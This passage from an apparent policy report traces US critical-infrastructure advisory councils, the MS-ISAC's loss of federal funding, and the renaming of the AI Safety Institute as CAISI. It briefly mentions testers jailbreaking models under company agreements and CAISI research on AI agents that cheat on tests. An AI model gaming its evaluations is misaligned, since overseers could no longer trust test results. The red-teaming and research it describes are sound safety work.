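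In January 2025 the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telecommunications companies. The January 20 memorandum removed the members of the department's advisory committees, including the board's, before the investigation was finished. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's list of committees closed in March does not include the board. A count of surviving committees would therefore show that it lasted through the first months of 2025, although it had no members to continue the investigation. Losing its members did more immediate damage to its technical work than losing its charter might have done, because new investigators would have to regain the telecommunications companies' trust while logs and memories of the intrusion grew older.

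The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had a different task. In April 2024, DHS announced that the board would advise its secretary on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, including new risks and ways to reduce them (DHS, 2024). Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. In November 2024, the department published a framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for safe AI among developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments. The board was based on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. It was closed in the same notice as CIPAC, after less than a year.

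The board's closure probably interrupted little technical work. The board gave advice and did not test models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had separate memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute that provided for testing. But the government lost a forum where AI developers met the utilities and transport companies that might use their systems. AI companies could still reach senior officials in other ways, but rural water utilities had far fewer.

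### What ANCHOR-CI changed

On July 1, 2026, the department published a notice establishing the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its councils advise the homeland security secretary through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the notice, *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). As with CIPAC, the secretary used section 871 to create the advisory body and exempt it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

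The notice provides for four types of council:

- Sector councils continue the old pairing of company and government councils for fields such as water or finance.
- Cross-sector councils deal with threats and dependencies that affect several sectors at once. The former CISA official suggested threats from AI as a possible subject.
- Industry councils are for businesses that serve many sectors without belonging neatly to one, such as makers of industrial control equipment.
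- Regional councils cover risks in one part of the country, and must include infrastructure in rural areas.

The wider range addresses the complaint that CIPAC kept each sector apart, but it also gives companies more meetings to staff. FDD warned of duplication, because many operators already attend regional and national bodies, and a company with sites in every state cannot send someone to every regional council.

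A larger change is that CISA's director has the final say on membership under ANCHOR-CI, whereas companies chose their own representatives under CIPAC. The agencies responsible for each sector can recommend members, but the director can appoint others or remove members. FDD argued that this could let CISA bring people together faster when a threat emerges. It also cited a 2022 finding by CISA's industry advisers that the sector councils varied in how much they could contribute.

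Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who now heads an industry-led coordination group, warned in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that closer federal control could weaken the independence that made discussions candid. Murray's group benefits if companies prefer self-governed forums, but the concern is reasonable. A hostile secretary could close CIPAC but could not choose who spoke for the water companies. Under ANCHOR-CI, a new CISA director can reshape the councils while leaving the framework in place. The councils could therefore lose their independence more easily, and outsiders are less likely to notice that than a closure.

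CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI differ less on openness than early reports suggested. Both are broadly exempt from the open-meeting law, and CIPAC's charter already allowed CISA to open a meeting. CyberScoop had reported in January that CIPAC meetings were "closed by default" and that the replacement was expected to give officials more freedom to open meetings or release transcripts. The frameworks differ more in the safeguards that outsiders could see. CIPAC's charter required public membership lists, records of every meeting and annual ethics training. Murray noted that the July notice omitted many such details and expected them to follow in bylaws or other guidance.

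Sources disagree on whether ANCHOR-CI protects companies as well as CIPAC did. FDD wrote that it preserves CIPAC's legal protections, but Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks CIPAC's liability protection. *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's information sharing center, called that protection one of CIPAC's most important features. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health sector's center, said industry leaders had relied on it to discuss sensitive vulnerabilities. According to the former department official in CyberScoop's January story, CIPAC protected a company when it spoke to many agencies and other companies at once, whereas CISA 2015 covered only conversations between one company and the government.

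The legal texts support FDD's reading. Section 871 lets a secretary waive the open-meeting rules but gives no power to protect a company from lawsuits or regulators. The 2022 charter contains no such protection either, and CISA described the changes in the 2024 renewal as administrative updates and clarifications. Companies may have been using "liability protection" loosely to mean that meetings were closed, which made it harder for regulators or opposing lawyers to act on what was said. If so, ANCHOR-CI has restored most of what they lost. But companies decide what to share on their own lawyers' advice, and they may stay quiet as long as they mistakenly believe a protection is gone. CISA could easily address that by publishing a plain statement of what the exemption covers, including that it never protected companies from liability.

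ANCHOR-CI lasts for two years, and the secretary can renew it for two more years at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC raised concerns about the limited terms and about liability, though CIPAC had the same limit. The first renewal is due in mid-2028, a few months before a presidential election. If the secretary renews it then, the next administration will start with well over a year of legal protection remaining, much as Biden's did in 2021. Without a renewal, the framework will expire, and the secretary will not have to announce anything.

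Judging the design described in the July accounts requires knowing which councils have met under it and whether the oil and gas sector has resumed sharing its findings. By November 2026, CISA had also identified about 100 companies it considered vital and was seeking talks with them about strengthening their systems, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026). Talks with one company at a time do not need an exemption from the advisory committee rules, so they could survive another closure of the councils. But a power company would not learn from them what a telecommunications company had just found unless officials passed it on.

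### Scoring the gap

The gap between CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI lasted 481 days, or just under 16 months, from March 7, 2025, to July 1, 2026. A comparison of lists of federal bodies from 2024 and late 2026 could easily miss it. CISA manages ANCHOR-CI as it managed CIPAC, and the work is much the same, so under Lewis's rules the change might count as a renaming rather than an ending. The eight components give a fuller record.

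| Component | March 2025 to June 2026 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | CIPAC closed; the companies' councils remained as private bodies | Restored for two years, with renewal possible |
| Mandate | No protected forum for joint advice | Restored, and extended to regions and industries |
| Money | Little at stake, since companies paid their own way | Depends on CISA's budget |
| Staff | Company experts kept their jobs; CIPAC's federal secretariat lost its role | CISA manages the councils |
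| Company agreements | Partly lost; the oil and gas sector withheld findings | Companies can take part if CISA approves them |
| Data and tools | The cross-sector call and other federal centers continued | No clear change |
| Legal protections | Exemption from open-meeting rules lost | Exemption restored; liability disputed |
| Publication | No joint recommendations through CIPAC | Detailed rules on records and openness still to come |

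The staff row shows why the councils were easier to restart than an AI testing body would be. Most of CIPAC's expertise came from company engineers and security officers, who kept running water plants and power grids throughout the gap and could return with more experience. The government employs CAISI's specialists and maintains its tests, so CAISI could lose both in a gap of the same length.

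## What happens to an information sharing center when federal money stops?

The same week it closed CIPAC, the Department of Homeland Security also cut its funding for information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), another kind of coordination body. An ISAC collects threat reports from its members, analyses them and warns the others. Most ISACs are private, so a secretary cannot close one as Noem closed CIPAC, but a department that funds one can withdraw its funding.

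The clearest case is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which a nonprofit called the Center for Internet Security runs for state and local governments. Most ISACs serve companies, but the MS-ISAC's members also join by choice. It lost all its federal money during 2025. It still operates, but by June 2026 it had only about 30% of its former members.

### How one member's report becomes everyone's warning

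Suppose malicious software starts encrypting files in a county's tax office. The county calls the center, whose operations desk is always open. Analysts help contain the attack and identify its technical traces, such as the address of the server the software contacts. They compare these with other members' reports and with data from sensors on members' networks. If the attack looks new, they send all members an alert that leaves out the county's name. A school district in another state can then block the server before the attackers reach the district. In the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026), Carlos Kizzee, who leads strategy at the MS-ISAC, describes sending such an alert while analysts are still helping the first victim.

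Members pay in large part for earlier access to the center's work, some of which later becomes public. According to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, advisories usually reach the public website within 72 hours of going to members, and finished analyses appear after about two weeks. The free feed of technical traces leaves out most of what analysts are still seeing in members' cases. Early access is the kind of members-only benefit that Olson recommended.

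Information sharing and analysis centers go back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. It instructed officials to encourage infrastructure owners to set up a center and left the design largely to those owners. It cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example because the agency exchanges so much information with people outside the federal government. The plan was for a single center for private industry, but companies built one for each sector, beginning with finance in 1999. A presidential directive cannot appropriate money, so each sector also had to work out how to pay for its center.

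### Who pays

Banks, insurers and other financial firms fund the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) through dues, with larger firms paying more, so a new administration has no federal award to cancel. Dues work well in finance because the firms are rich and an attack on one can quickly cost the others money. They work less well where the members that most need warnings are the least able to pay.

The electricity sector avoids that problem by making payment compulsory, so companies can't leave the cost to others. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid, runs the Electricity ISAC (E-ISAC). Under a 2005 law, the corporation charges the companies that deliver power, roughly in proportion to how much they deliver, and a federal energy regulator approves its American budget each year. Utilities covered by the reliability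 standards must report certain cyber incidents to the E-ISAC, but sharing anything more is voluntary. The E-ISAC depends on candour, but its parent organisation can penalise utilities, so the corporation keeps the E-ISAC's staff apart from its enforcement staff.

The MS-ISAC and its counterpart for election offices, the Election Infrastructure ISAC (EI-ISAC), relied on federal awards to the Center for Internet Security. Membership was free, which attracted thousands of small governments that would never have paid dues.

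| Center | Main source of money | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Dues from financial firms | Each member, for its own share |
| E-ISAC | Compulsory charges on utilities | Congress, or the regulator that approves the budget |
| EI-ISAC, to early 2025 | Federal award | CISA |
| MS-ISAC, to September 2025 | Federal cooperative agreement, with some paid services | CISA |
| MS-ISAC, from October 2025 | Dues, with subsidies from its operator | Each member, or the operator |

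Federal awards paid for the widest coverage, but a single agency could end it. Compulsory charges seem the most durable of these arrangements, but they require a law and an industry that regulators already know how to bill.

### Two cuts in seven months

On March 6, 2025, the day before CIPAC's closure took effect, the government cancelled ten categories of the MS-ISAC's work, including threat analysis, incident response, training and help for new members. The cut came to $10 million, about half of the center's budget, according to the National Association of Counties. Federal money continued until September 30 for the center's advisories, its network sensors and a service that blocks malicious web addresses.

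The Center for Internet Security covered the funding gap itself, spending more than $1 million a month, or roughly $7 million by the end of September. Kizzee told county officials that the alternative was to stop the work and restructure, which would have harmed many governments. On June 23 the center introduced annual fees that rise with a government's operating budget. It offered 18 months for the price of 12 to any single organisation that registered before September 1.

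Meanwhile, supporters tried to get the federal money back. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program* describes an August letter to Congress from five associations of state and local officials and a September letter from 30 cybersecurity professionals. Larry Clinton of the Internet Security Alliance signed the September letter, although he had called CIPAC fundamentally flawed. Congress did not act, and on September 29 CISA confirmed that the cooperative agreement would end the next day.

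CISA cancelled part of the center's award in March and let the rest expire in September. Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap* supports this by listing the services that still had federal support until the last day. Some accounts combine the two losses. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center*, for example, describes a single $10 million cut, followed by emergency money that ran out in September. The difference matters when drafting such an agreement because an agency needs a permitted ground to terminate an award early, but not to let it expire. A stricter termination clause might have prevented the March cut, but it would not have prevented the September expiry.

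### How many members left

Published figures for the MS-ISAC's membership range from 11 to more than 18,000, mostly because they count different things.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of federal funding | 18,574 | All member organisations, including all 56 states and territories |
| February 2026 | 11 | States that had bought membership for their local governments as well |
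| June 2026 | 21 states and 2 territories | State and territorial governments that were members |
| June 2026 | About 2,700 | Local bodies with a membership of their own |
| June 2026 | 2,895 | Further organisations covered by 15 statewide memberships |
| June 2026 | 5,618 | All member organisations |
| November 2026 | 16 | States with statewide memberships |

The February figure comes from StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) and the November figure from the National Association of Counties. The others come from Cybersecurity Dive, whose June report is the most complete. The four parts of its count add up to the total of 5,618. The center had lost 12,956 members, or 70%, nearly all of them local bodies. John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, called keeping almost half the states a "huge success." The center kept 21 of 50, but that figure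 gives little information about the towns and school districts in the other 29.

Protection probably fell more slowly than membership. In February the center said it had not removed anyone. By June thousands of local governments had neither paid nor cancelled, and the center had only just begun to remove them, starting with those that used few of its services. The old total of 18,574 also overstated the center's reach. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, a defence of the center's threat intelligence, reports just over 7,500 subscribers to its live threat feeds, well under half of that total. Many free members may have joined and then rarely used the service.

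Most states that have publicly described leaving did so because of money. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost their shared view of threats. Connecticut found the money for a year but was unsure about the next. Mississippi's security chief told Government Technology that the new fees came after the state had set its budget. Kentucky is the exception. It reviewed its own security programs and concluded that membership was not worth the price. Governments don't have to make that judgment about a free service, so some of the 70% may reflect governments that had little use for the center.

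Later evidence is mildly encouraging. The center sells memberships by the year, and statewide memberships began on October 1, 2025, so the earliest came up for renewal in October 2026. The count of 16 states, one more than in June, dates from about then. Many single organisations took the 18-month offer and will not have to renew until late December 2026 or early 2027, so the center cannot yet know how many towns will pay a second time.

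### Whether the warnings got worse

The Center for Internet Security says its intelligence is about as good as before, and better in some respects. It acknowledges that staff cuts at first hurt its ability to analyze, produce and distribute reports, but says that automation and fewer requests from federal agencies for help with their own products later made up for the loss. It also argues that it lost little data. Federal sources had supplied over 35% of the material its analysts took in, but on average less than 2% of that was both unique and shareable, and the center had already begun to drop the weaker sources in 2024.

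This account comes from an organisation that sells memberships, and the center has not said how many staff it lost. But the figures from June partly support the account. The center was still collecting data from roughly 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. Most of the 18,574 members can never have had a sensor, so thousands could leave without reducing the number of sensors.

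A simple model shows how a center can lose most of its members and still spot most large attacks. Suppose that attackers choose *n* victims at random from the center's former members, that a share *p* of those are still members, and that every member reports what happens to it. The chance that the center hears of the attack is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 30%, the center would hear of 30% of attacks on one victim, 83% of attacks on five, and 97% of attacks on ten. It would hear later than it used to, because attackers would hit an average of two or three other victims before reaching a member. Its alerts would go directly to only 30% of the places that used to receive them. Real members don't report everything, so the true detection rates are lower, but detection of attacks on several victims should still fall much less than coverage.

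The governments that dropped out bear most of the loss. They wait days or weeks for the public versions, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that they may also struggle to keep affordable cyber insurance, because insurers consider ISAC membership. The smallest governments are the most exposed. In June the center had 1,592 members or prospective members with yearly budgets under $25 million, and it was subsidising 254 of them. Gilligan would not say how long the subsidies would last.

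The data will probably shrink later, for two reasons. The center promised to honour existing contracts for paid services until they ended, even for governments that had not joined under the new terms. It also guaranteed federally funded protection for members' devices only until September 30, 2026. The June figures predate that deadline, so they don't reflect any devices that dropped out after it.

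The fall in federal requests helped members by freeing the center's analysts to write more for them, but it also points to a loss of federal cooperation, which is a different interpretation from the center's own. The center and CISA used to produce warnings together, and the center says requests for that work have almost entirely stopped since early 2025, even though CISA had promised to continue both information sharing and joint products. This evidence suggests that the center kept much of its technical capacity while working less with the federal government.

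### What CISA offered instead

CISA described the end of the agreement as a move to a "new model" in which state and local governments would take more responsibility and deal with the agency directly. It never publicly argued that the MS-ISAC had failed. Nick Andersen, the agency's head of cybersecurity, said the change would put power "directly into the hands of our state and local partners." The new model consists of grants, free vulnerability scans and phishing tests, regional advisers, help coordinating responses to attacks, and regular calls for the people who monitor government networks.

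These services are useful, but most help one government at a time. A scan can find a weakness in a county's network, but it doesn't tell the county who has just broken into its neighbour's. The calls come closest to what an ISAC does, but a scheduled call is a slow way to share a warning that may matter within hours. The Center for Internet Security also claims that most of the threat intelligence CISA used to send to state and local governments came from the MS-ISAC's data. If so, CISA's direct warnings will be worse unless it and the MS-ISAC keep working together. CISA had also shrunk sharply by then, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that many state and local officials were unsure how far they could rely on it.

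The grants were an awkward substitute. CISA pointed governments to the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in September 2025, but the program's rules barred them from spending the money on the MS-ISAC. In July 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handles the grants, relaxed the rule in part. According to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026), governments could now buy individual services from a membership organisation but could not pay a bundled fee, because the agency could not judge whether the price was reasonable. By October the center was using the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* to advertise a further change.

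If that rule holds, federal money can reach the center again, this time through governments that choose to buy from it. This arrangement is sturdier than the old one because no single cancellation would remove all the money, though a change to the grant rules could still hurt the center. It also leaves out towns that lack the staff to apply. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wants to restore the direct funding. *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that he had also written to every governor. In November 2026 the center still had no direct federal funding.

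It has also sought help from industry. In September 2026 it announced a pilot in which state and local governments would use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff, so the tools could help them considerably. But the tools do not replace reports from neighbouring governments, and a company can end a pilot more easily than an agency can end an award.

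### The election offices lost their own center

In February 2025, during a review of CISA's work on elections, the agency's acting director, Bridget Bean, ended funding for the EI-ISAC in an internal memo. The Center for Internet Security stopped supporting the EI-ISAC in March, citing the loss of funding. The Center paid to keep the MS-ISAC going but did not do the same for the EI-ISAC. Election offices now have to buy MS-ISAC membership to keep their benefits.

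The choice is understandable. An election office is often part of a county that could already join the MS-ISAC, and a nonprofit with one reserve fund would naturally spend it on the center with more members. Governments were also already buying services from the MS-ISAC, which gave it some income and some evidence that members would pay. The loss to election offices is harder to see because they can still receive general warnings, but they no longer have a center whose staff works only on threats to elections. The operator's website still listed the EI-ISAC among its memberships in October 2026, so someone checking for the name could easily conclude that it was still operating.

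| Component | MS-ISAC after September 2025 | EI-ISAC after March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Unaffected, as part of a private nonprofit | Operator ended its support; the name remains |
| Mandate | Unchanged | No separate center for elections |
| Money | Dues and subsidies replaced federal funds | Gone |
| Staff | Reduced, by an undisclosed number | No dedicated support |
| Company agreements (here, memberships) | Down 70% by June 2026 | Offices must join the MS-ISAC |
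| Data and tools | Sensors and devices down slightly by June 2026 | Available through paid MS-ISAC membership |
| Legal protections | Depend on CISA 2015, not on the award | The same |
| Publication | Continues, with members served first | Through the MS-ISAC |

Private status protected the MS-ISAC's legal existence and mandate, and its operator's reserves sustained much of the rest of the center until it found paying members. Kizzee's *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* describes an interim board through which those members now help govern the center. This should make it more responsive to them, and perhaps less attentive to the governments that left.

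### A center for AI threats

While one federal agency was winding down support for the MS-ISAC, the White House proposed a new ISAC for artificial intelligence. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI-ISAC with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Existing ISACs serve a sector or a group of governments. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first to deal with a technology that every sector uses.

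AI developers would tell one another and the government about threats such as self-directed malicious software or flaws in AI models, and the government could then warn hospitals, banks and power companies. The MS-ISAC does something similar for counties, but here the companies reporting the threats would often not be the ones that needed the warning.

Six months later, the center was still being planned. Andersen told reporters on February 3, 2026 that a draft memo with several options was circulating within government and that there was no launch date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes Andersen on the need for "the right balance" between government and industry leadership. Officials also wanted to avoid duplicating private groups or building a center so unsatisfactory that companies would set up a rival. By early December 2026, there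 was no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened.

Another body had taken on part of the work. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse in which AI developers and operators of essential services share software flaws that advanced AI systems have found, and coordinate the repairs. It followed an executive order President Trump signed in June. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists CISA among the agencies running it, along with the Treasury and the Department of War. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that developers of open-source models take part. Gold Eagle is narrower than an ISAC, which also passes on news of attacks in progress. It rests on an executive order that a later president could revoke in a day.

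CISA's place in this work is uncertain too. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that public discussions of a new White House AI task force had left the agency out. Experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. If the AI-ISAC goes ahead under the Department of Homeland Security, it may have to compete for companies' attention with bodies closer to the president.

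It is still undecided who would pay for the center. Dues like those of FS-ISAC would keep it from depending on a federal award that could be cancelled. The leading AI developers could easily afford them, but a rural water utility, which needs the warnings at least as much, could not. Developers could pay for everyone, but they would then have strong influence over what the center told the public about their own products. A federal award would avoid that problem, but it would bring back the dependence on federal money that led the MS-ISAC to lose most of its members.

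Even a well-funded center would have trouble keeping AI developers' reports anonymous. When a center serves thousands of counties, an analyst can conceal a county's identity by leaving its name off an alert. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so rivals could often guess which of them had reported a flaw. A developer might therefore withhold the reports that the others most needed, unless the center could warn them without describing the model or the incident in much detail.

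## What carried on when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed?

Most of the testing carried on, and the number of companies taking part grew. The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. By May 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it CAISI, revised both agreements and added three more. But the institute lost its first director, its new mandate left out AI's effects on society, and its consortium of outside organisations went quiet.

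### What the Biden administration built

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the administration announced the institute two days later at a British summit on AI safety. NIST (2023) described the institute as part of its response to the order. The order had asked for guidance on generative AI and on labelling AI-made content, and for ways to test what AI systems can do. NIST does not regulate companies, so they worked with the institute by choice. By May 2024 the institute had a presence in the San Francisco area, according to NIST's announcement of its strategy.

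Congress had told NIST to do work of this kind before the institute existed. NIST's list of its congressional mandates includes the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which directs the agency to expand its AI staff, set up places to test AI systems, and carry out the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Neither law required NIST to create such an institute.

The institute was small and new. Its budget was about $10 million in both fiscal 2024 and 2025, if *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the vendor Granted AI, is right. Most of its employees were still on probation in February 2025, according to Fortune journalist Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025).

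NIST also set up a consortium to work with the institute on guidelines and tests. NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, data or models. NIST had received over 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium began with about 200 members and grew to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Most members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner.

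### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

The memoranda of August 2024 provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, according to NIST. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that institute shared the results with the American one, according to SC Media.

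According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisers in March 2026, a company that signs such a memorandum gives testers more than early access. It also waives the terms of service that could otherwise bar them from trying to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to ignore its safeguards. The testers then share their results with the company in confidence so that it can improve those safeguards. Developers that do not sign do not get this private advice.

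Either side could withdraw from the memoranda. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding, and NIST announced no end date or penalty for withdrawal. A company that left would have lost the private results and perhaps some goodwill, but the memorandum gave the government no power to demand the company's next model.

These agreements went further than the voluntary AI safety commitments that companies had been making to the White House since 2023, because they gave a government team access to models. FedScoop reported that 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had made the commitments by August 2024. The commitments included promises to invest in research on cybersecurity and discrimination and to work on watermarks for AI-generated content, according to TechYes.

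The commitments seem to have faded without anyone formally ending them. NIST said in August 2024 that its tests would build on them. In May 2026 it described its agreements with companies as reflecting the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and did not mention the commitments. There is no public sign that the new administration renounced them or asked companies whether they were keeping them. Some companies may still be doing what they promised, but none of their work with government still appears to be based on the commitments.

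### Why revoking Biden's order did not close the institute

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, but the institute stayed open. NIST had set it up to help carry out tasks the order assigned, using powers from Congress. The consortium's founding notice named the order as a source of its priorities, but for legal authority it cited statutes, including the law on cooperative research agreements and a law on NIST's AI work.

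NIST could therefore replace one president's instructions with another's. When it relaunched the consortium in May 2026, it cited the 2020 act, the AI Action Plan, and an order Trump signed three days after taking office (NIST, 2026).

The statutes left the commerce secretary free to close the institute, but the new secretary, Howard Lutnick, viewed NIST favorably. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick called it "an essential hub of knowledge of the American government" and said AI needed a light-touch approach based on standards, as in cybersecurity. Some Republicans in Congress also valued the agency's AI work. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* quoted Senator Mike Rounds, who helped lead the Senate's AI caucus, as saying NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services across government.

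### The losses of early 2025

The institute lost its leaders first. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of the year to run a private standards organisation. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. Neither post had a permanent holder by February 20. In June, slides from NIST (2025) showed Craig Burkhardt as NIST's acting director and listed six other acting leaders, including the chief financial officer and the chief counsel.

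The institute was also absent from an international AI summit in Paris that February. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* cited a Reuters report that none of the institute's staff would attend. Vice President JD Vance argued there for less regulation of AI, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. The institute missed a chance to meet its foreign counterparts, but its absence did not take away its access to any company's models.

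On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 people at NIST, about 15% of the agency's roughly 3,400 employees. That figure is the one most often cited for the staff losses, but it refers to planned dismissals across the whole agency, and no public count shows how many people left the institute.

The plan still seriously threatened the institute because it targeted employees on probation, which usually lasts a year. A long-established laboratory would have had few such employees, but the institute could have lost most of its team. Meyer wrote that the institute was "effectively done for", which turned out to be wrong. Hiring remained a concern, and in March 2026 NIST asked its advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

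### The old mandate and the new one

Lutnick announced the new name on June 3, 2025, four months after Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its own institute. The Department of Commerce complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute's guidelines had always been voluntary, so it had no power to limit anyone.

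The statement's list of tasks is more informative than the complaint. The table compares those tasks with what NIST published about the institute and its consortium in 2023 and 2024.

| Subject | Biden administration, 2023–24 | Trump administration, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure |
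| Model testing | Capabilities, limitations, risks and impacts, with a focus on potential harm | Risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Guidelines | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Measuring and improving the security of AI, and helping industry write voluntary standards |
| Work with companies | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, with the center as industry's main contact in government |
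| Foreign AI systems | No specific task | Assess their capabilities and spread, and look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| AI-generated content | Guidance and tools for authenticating content | Not mentioned |
| AI's effects on society | Study how people understand and use AI in different settings | Not mentioned |
| Other federal agencies | Evaluate AI and build test environments together | Evaluate AI together, with defense and intelligence agencies named |
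| Other countries | Share best practices and coordinate tests with allies | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure American dominance of international standards |

The voluntary agreements and the tests for dangerous capabilities survived the renaming. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* emphasised that guidance and testing would continue, though with a lighter touch. The largest additions concern foreign AI, and the largest omissions are fairness, AI-generated content and other effects on the public.

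Some of the work omitted from CAISI's mandate continued elsewhere in NIST. The March 2026 slides describe two programmes in the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, one that tests generative AI, including deepfakes, and another that helps organisations judge how AI systems affect people.

The word "demonstrable" could narrow the center's work more than the missing subjects do. Officials could use it to exclude dangers that no one has yet shown in a real system, although finding such dangers early is one reason to test models before release. The center has still looked beyond familiar threats, and by March 2026 it had published research on how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, try to cheat on tests.

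The 2025 statement's limits on CAISI also loosened in practice. Under the statement, CAISI was to lead unclassified evaluations, but the company agreements announced in May 2026 support testing in classified settings.

### The consortium went quiet

The consortium changed more than the testing team did, and it began changing before the institute was renamed. In March 2025, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired story republished by EMEA Tribune, reported that a new agreement for members had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them. The agreement also removed work on tracing and labelling AI-generated content, and members were asked to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The following month, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) described the directive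 on ideological bias as beginning to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

On May 29, 2026, NIST changed the consortium's name to the NIST AI Consortium and widened its scope to include innovation and the adoption of American AI. It announced six task groups, on subjects such as evaluation methods and standard ways to document AI systems. One of them, on chemical and biological security, was "restarting", so it must have stopped at some point. Existing members had to sign an amendment, so an organisation unhappy with the new direction had to agree to it or leave.

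It is unclear how much work the consortium did in the meantime. NIST had promised in 2023 that its work would be open and transparent, but FedScoop found no public records of its meetings, goals or achievements. The May 2026 notice described its research as "ongoing", but two months later NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said activities would "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests a long slowdown.

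NIST also limited what members could say. The amended agreement gives them a set statement for describing their part in the consortium, and NIST warned that it would act against anyone who went beyond it. Members must get NIST's clearance before publishing an opinion article. The rules protect NIST from companies that might claim its endorsement, but they make it harder for outsiders to learn whether the consortium is doing anything useful.

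The subjects on which NIST seeks help changed too. The 2023 notice listed 17 areas of expertise. By October 2026, the call for members from NIST listed 11, and used "super intelligence" where the earlier notice had said "AI". Ten of the 11 matched areas on the old list, and the new one was security vulnerabilities. The seven that had gone were:

- AI safety
- trustworthy AI
- responsible AI
- AI fairness
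- red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses
- teamwork between people and AI
- methods that study technology together with its social setting

Work can continue after a document stops mentioning it. CAISI described its own automated red-teaming system in March 2026, although the list no longer includes that skill. One of the six task groups has "bias effects" in its name and studies misinformation, mainly to help intelligence analysts use AI. Yet the AI Action Plan had told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its general guide to AI risk.

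The consortium's membership formally continued. NIST counted more than 290 organisations in March 2026, and the list it publishes under the new name still includes Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and Black in AI. But belonging to a consortium that rarely meets requires very little of a company, so membership shows less commitment than handing over an unreleased model.

### The eight components in May 2026

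The testing center seemed to be in better shape than the consortium. The table covers January 2025 to May 2026 but excludes disruptions that began in April 2026 under the same president.

| Component | State of the testing center |
|---|---|
| Legal existence | Kept by the commerce secretary's decision, with no statute of its own |
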